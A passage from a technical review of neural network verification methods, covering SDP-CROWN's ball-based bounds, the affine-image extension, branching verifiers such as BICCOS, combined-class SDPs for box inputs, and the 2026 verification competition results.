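c·v − g·z  ≤  c·v − g·z + ½λ(ρ² − ‖z − ẑ‖²)
```

Now write z = v − n, where n = max(0, −z). Because vn = 0 for each neuron, z² = v² + n², and the right-hand side becomes

```
½λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²)  +  Σ [ (cᵢ − gᵢ + λẑᵢ)vᵢ − ½λvᵢ²  +  (gᵢ − λẑᵢ)nᵢ − ½λnᵢ² ].
```

At most one of vᵢ and nᵢ is positive, and at − ½λt² is never more than a²/(2λ) for t ≥ 0, or more than 0 if a is negative. This gives the bound:

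```
h(g, λ) = ½λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/2λ) Σ φᵢ²
φᵢ      = max( cᵢ − gᵢ + λẑᵢ,  gᵢ − λẑᵢ,  0 )
```

*SDP-CROWN* derives the minimisation version of this formula by taking the dual of an SDP with one 3×3 matrix per neuron. Using small matrices does not loosen the bound, because the ball constraint contains no products of different neurons. The best λ gives the value of that SDP, and any other positive λ still gives a valid bound. A general SDP has on the order of n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons, while this method adds only one unknown per layer to α-CROWN.

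For deeper layers, the method needs a ball around the pre-activations of each layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so multiplying the input radius by the largest singular value of each weight matrix gives a valid radius. The centre is the clean image's pre-activation. (As printed, the formula for the centre multiplies the weight matrices together without applying the ReLUs in between, which is wrong if any clean pre-activation is negative.)

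### The exact case and the factor √n

If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ is ‖φ‖/ρ, and the constant simplifies to

```
h = ρ‖φ‖₂,    with  φᵢ = max(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0).
```

No constant smaller than ρ‖φ‖ is valid for these slopes, because c·v − g·z equals ρ‖φ‖ when each zᵢ has magnitude ρφᵢ/‖φ‖ and the right sign. The sign is positive if cᵢ − gᵢ is larger than gᵢ, and negative if gᵢ is larger.

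With the box [−ρ, ρ] for each neuron, the triangle cut is v ≤ ½(z + ρ). A neuron with a positive weight has slope ½cᵢ and φᵢ = ½cᵢ, while a neuron with a negative weight has φᵢ = 0. The constant from the box is therefore ρ times the sum of the φᵢ, compared with ρ times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is at most √n, when all n weights are positive and equal, and it is 1 if only one weight is positive. (The experiments section of *SDP-CROWN* describes the improvement as at least √n, but the theorem gives at most √n.)

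In the two-neuron example, the objective is v₁ + v₂ and z lies in the unit disc. The two methods give

```
box:    v₁ + v₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1
ball:   v₁ + v₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 0.707
```

so the constant shrinks by a factor of √2. The final bound improves by less, because ½(z₁ + z₂) can itself reach 0.707 on the disc. The bounds are 1.707 and 1.414, and the second is the true maximum. With n neurons, they would be ½(n + √n) and √n, so the improvement in the final bound is about half of √n for large n.

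The gap in the paper's three-layer example is less convincing. The network computes |x₁ − x₂| on a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1), where the true maximum is √2. SDP-CROWN proves an upper bound of √2, while bound propagation proves only 2 because its neuron limits come from interval arithmetic, which puts x₁ − x₂ in [−2, 2]. Propagating linear expressions instead gives the exact interval, [−√2, √2], and ordinary bound propagation then also proves √2.

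The network with three directions in a disc is a better test because the interval [−1, 1] is already correct for each of its six neurons. Its weight matrix multiplies every length by √3, so the pre-activations lie in a ball of radius √3. All slopes are ½, and the linear parts cancel in pairs. The resulting bound is √3 · ½√6, or about 2.121, whereas the box gives 3. A single inequality therefore gives the same bound as the basic SDP for this network, about 0.121 above the true maximum of 2.

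Away from the centre, the bound can be loose even for one neuron. On [−5, 1], with the objective v, the best λ is ¼, which gives a bound of 1.125. This matches the hand calculation, and other slopes can't improve it. An extension in the paper's appendix adds triangle cuts to intersect the ball or an ellipsoid with the neuron intervals, which would lower this bound to 1.

### Networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants

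*SDP-CROWN* compares verifiers on 200 images per network, all with ball inputs. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with the average time per image in brackets. "Attack limit" is the share of images on which an attack failed. The "norm product" method bounds the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the largest singular values of the weight matrices.

| Network | Neurons | Attack limit | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Norm product | SDP-CROWN | Full SDP |
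|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 994 | 54 | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 41 (173 s) | 29 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 53 (0.3 h) |
| Digits, small convolutional | 5,598 | 84.5 | 0 (17 s) | 19.5 (248 s) | 77.5 | 81.5 (12 s) | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 59.5 | 0 (8.7 s) | 3 (290 s) | 33 | 49.5 (16 s) | – |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 72.5 | 2.5 (47 s) | 6 (286 s) | 47.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | – |

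GCP-CROWN adds branching to bound propagation. It splits an undecided neuron into an active and an inactive case, bounds each case separately, and repeats until it certifies every case or runs out of time. It also adds cuts from a mixed-integer solver.

SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of images on the largest network, in about a minute each. No full SDP solver has handled a network this large. But much of this result is due to the training, because the experimenters retrained every network to have a Lipschitz constant of about 1, which keeps the propagated balls small. The low constant also lets the norm product, which takes about a second or less, outperform all the box-based methods except on the fully connected network. SDP-CROWN improves on the norm product by only 3.5 and 4 percentage points on the two digit-recognition networks, but by about 16 points on the two CIFAR-10 networks.

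The full SDP ran only on the smallest network, where Chiu and Zhang's solver certified 53% of images. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, which closes about 60% of the gap between α-CROWN and the full SDP, in less than 1/400 of the time. The full SDP also had tighter neuron limits, computed by solving an LP for every pre-activation. It is unknown how much of the remaining 20 points comes from those limits and how much from the SDP.

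**The 53% figure is probably too high.** In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues retested the same network at the same radius and reported an attack limit of 50.5%. On 200 images, this means that attacks succeeded on at least five of the 106 images that the full SDP had supposedly certified. α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the norm product have the same scores in both papers, so a difference in the network or images is unlikely. The solver optimises a nonconvex factorisation, so, as with (DNN)², its value is not a valid bound until a dual certificate confirms it. An unconverged or uncertified run could explain the discrepancy, which neither paper discusses.

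### Ordinary networks and affine images

The singular-value estimate for ball radii works badly for ordinary networks. For one digit classifier with standard training, the product of the layers' norms is 1,132, so the propagated ball is far larger than the set of pre-activations it encloses. That set may also be long in some directions and narrow in others, so a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid can't fit it closely.

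Chiu and colleagues keep the equation z = Wx + b as part of the description of the set, which they call an affine image. The derivation of the previous bound then needs one change. Let x lie in a ball of radius ρ around x̂, let ẑ = Wx̂ + b, and give each neuron its own multiplier λᵢ. The constant becomes

```
h = ½ρ²Λ + ½ Σ ( φᵢ²/λᵢ − λᵢẑᵢ² ),
```

where Λ is any upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of K = Wᵀdiag(λ)W. With equal multipliers and the largest singular value of W, this is the SDP-CROWN formula again.

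The condition that Λ bounds the largest eigenvalue is a semidefinite constraint on a dense matrix. To avoid solving an SDP, Chiu and colleagues replace it with a test on the rows of K:

```
Λ  ≥  Kᵢᵢ + Σ(j≠i) (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Kᵢⱼ|      for every row i  (and Λ ≥ 0)
```

The positive numbers lᵢ are extra parameters to optimise. By Gershgorin's theorem, every Λ that passes this test bounds the largest eigenvalue. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact in K only if some window covers both, so most entries of K are zero and a graphics processor can evaluate the test quickly. The method also optimises the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. It competes with SDP solvers on speed, but it is itself a weakened SDP.

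A fair comparison separates single bounds from bounds computed with branching. The branching method in the next table is BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024). It learns cuts from cases it has already certified. For example, if it has certified the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them active. With sᵢ = 1 if neuron i is active and 0 otherwise, this gives the cut s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1, which can tighten the bound in other branches. Zhou and colleagues also try to shorten each cut by dropping neurons whose state wasn't needed for the proof.

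All the inputs are balls, and the scores are certified accuracy in percent:

| Network and training | Attack limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | BICCOS, branching | Affine image, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, small Lipschitz constant | 50.5 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, small Lipschitz constant | 72.5 | 2.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 6 | 70.5 |
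| Digits, standard | 98 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 30.5 | 86.5 |
| Digits, adversarial | 98.5 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 75.5 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 25 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv) | 63.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 13.5 | 49 |

On the last network, BICCOS beats SDP-CROWN, but only because it branches. The affine-image bound without branching beats BICCOS on every network in the table. With branching, it comes within about two points of the attack limit on three of them, and it averages 7 to 49 seconds per image, depending on the network. These runs used newer hardware than the 2025 comparison and a time limit of 150 seconds instead of 300.

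These results show only indirectly which constraints matter in a large network. Neither SDP-CROWN nor the affine-image method contains slope constraints or products of different neurons, so the gains over α-CROWN don't depend on them. The ablation by Chiu and colleagues varies the slopes, the affine image and the numbers lᵢ. For networks with small Lipschitz constants, optimising the slopes alone gave essentially the same bounds as the full method. For ordinary networks, adding the affine image clearly improved the bounds further, although Chiu and colleagues imposed it only in the first layer. The ablation never removes complementarity or the triangle cuts, so it can't separate their contributions. Separating them would require runs that use the same slopes, neuron limits and optimiser but differ in a single ReLU constraint.

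### Box inputs and many classes

Results for balls are weak evidence about boxes of a similar nominal size. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a ball of radius ρ contains a box only if the box's half-width is at most ρ/28. The radius of 0.15 for the digit classifier with standard training therefore covers simultaneous changes of up to about 0.005 in every pixel, about a fifth of the 0.026 usually used for the 9×100 network. Chiu and colleagues extend their theorem to box inputs but test only balls.

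In July 2026, Boyer and colleagues published tests of SDPs on box inputs. Their method combines all wrong classes into one problem by giving each class j a variable βⱼ and requiring these variables to sum to 1. In the exact problem, βⱼ is 1 for the most dangerous class and 0 for the others. The SDP allows fractional values and adds the products of β with the last hidden layer to the final layer block.

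The results below give the number of images certified out of those classified correctly, and the average time per image over all classes. The pixel changes are 0.026, 0.015 and 0.001.

| Network | LayerSDP | LayerSDP with 10% of product cuts | Combined SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9×100 | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 25 of 96, 5,896 s |
| Digits, 9×200 | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 71 of 100, 5,054 s |
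| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image | 121 of 139, 2,091 s |

With 100 classes, solving one problem instead of 99 is clearly worthwhile. The combined SDP took 35 minutes per image, while LayerSDP took about 20 hours on the single image that Boyer and colleagues tried. The 139 correctly classified images come from a sample of 1,000, so the network's accuracy is only 14%. With ten classes, the results are mixed. On 9×100, the combined SDP certified fewer images than LayerSDP and took ten times as long.

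Combining the classes can't tighten the bound by itself. If β is 1 for the class whose separate SDP has the worst bound, that SDP's solution is feasible for the combined SDP with the same cuts, provided that it respects the precomputed limits on the class scores. The better result on 9×200 must therefore come mainly from other differences. The most obvious is that the combined SDP uses 60% of the product cuts, while the separate ones use 10%. Eliminating always-active neurons has the opposite effect, because it loosens the relaxation once the matrix has been split.

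Comparing the two LayerSDP columns comes closer to isolating the effect of one constraint. Adding 10% of the product cuts certified no extra images on either digit network and multiplied the time by seven on one and thirteen on the other. Lan and colleagues had reported that adding up to 20% of the cuts doubled the share of certified images on 9×100. Boyer and colleagues trained their own versions of the networks and used images from the training set, so their test isn't an exact replication. But their results show that the benefit of these cuts varies between networks of the same shape.

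Boyer and colleagues don't compare any of these SDPs with a bound-propagation verifier, although they compute the neuron limits with α,β-CROWN, which adds branching to α-CROWN. Their results therefore show how the SDP methods compare with each other, but not whether an SDP was the best choice for these networks.

### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming.

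The leading tools combine a fast bound with branching. α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor, adds the cuts of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. The description of α,β-CROWN doesn't list SDP-CROWN, although Huan Zhang, who advises the team, also worked on that method. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, uses bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and its own branching solver. PyRAT propagates zonotopes and branches on inputs or neurons.

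An SDP would be hard to use under the competition's conditions. One benchmark, CORA, consists of fully connected image classifiers and allows 1.5 hours for 180 problems, an average of 30 seconds each. LayerSDP, the fastest SDP in Boyer and colleagues' tests on digits, took 559 seconds per image on 9×100 with a 64-core processor. An unfinished run scores zero, a correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Some of the other networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million parameters, are far too large for full SDP solvers.

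The standings also don't measure performance on ball inputs, where SDP-based bounds have their clearest advantage. Robustness problems use boxes under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe. The neuron intervals define a box exactly, so the √n argument for SDP-CROWN doesn't apply at the input. The hidden layers can still produce sets that a box approximates poorly, but nobody has yet published a test of the affine-image method on the competition's problems.
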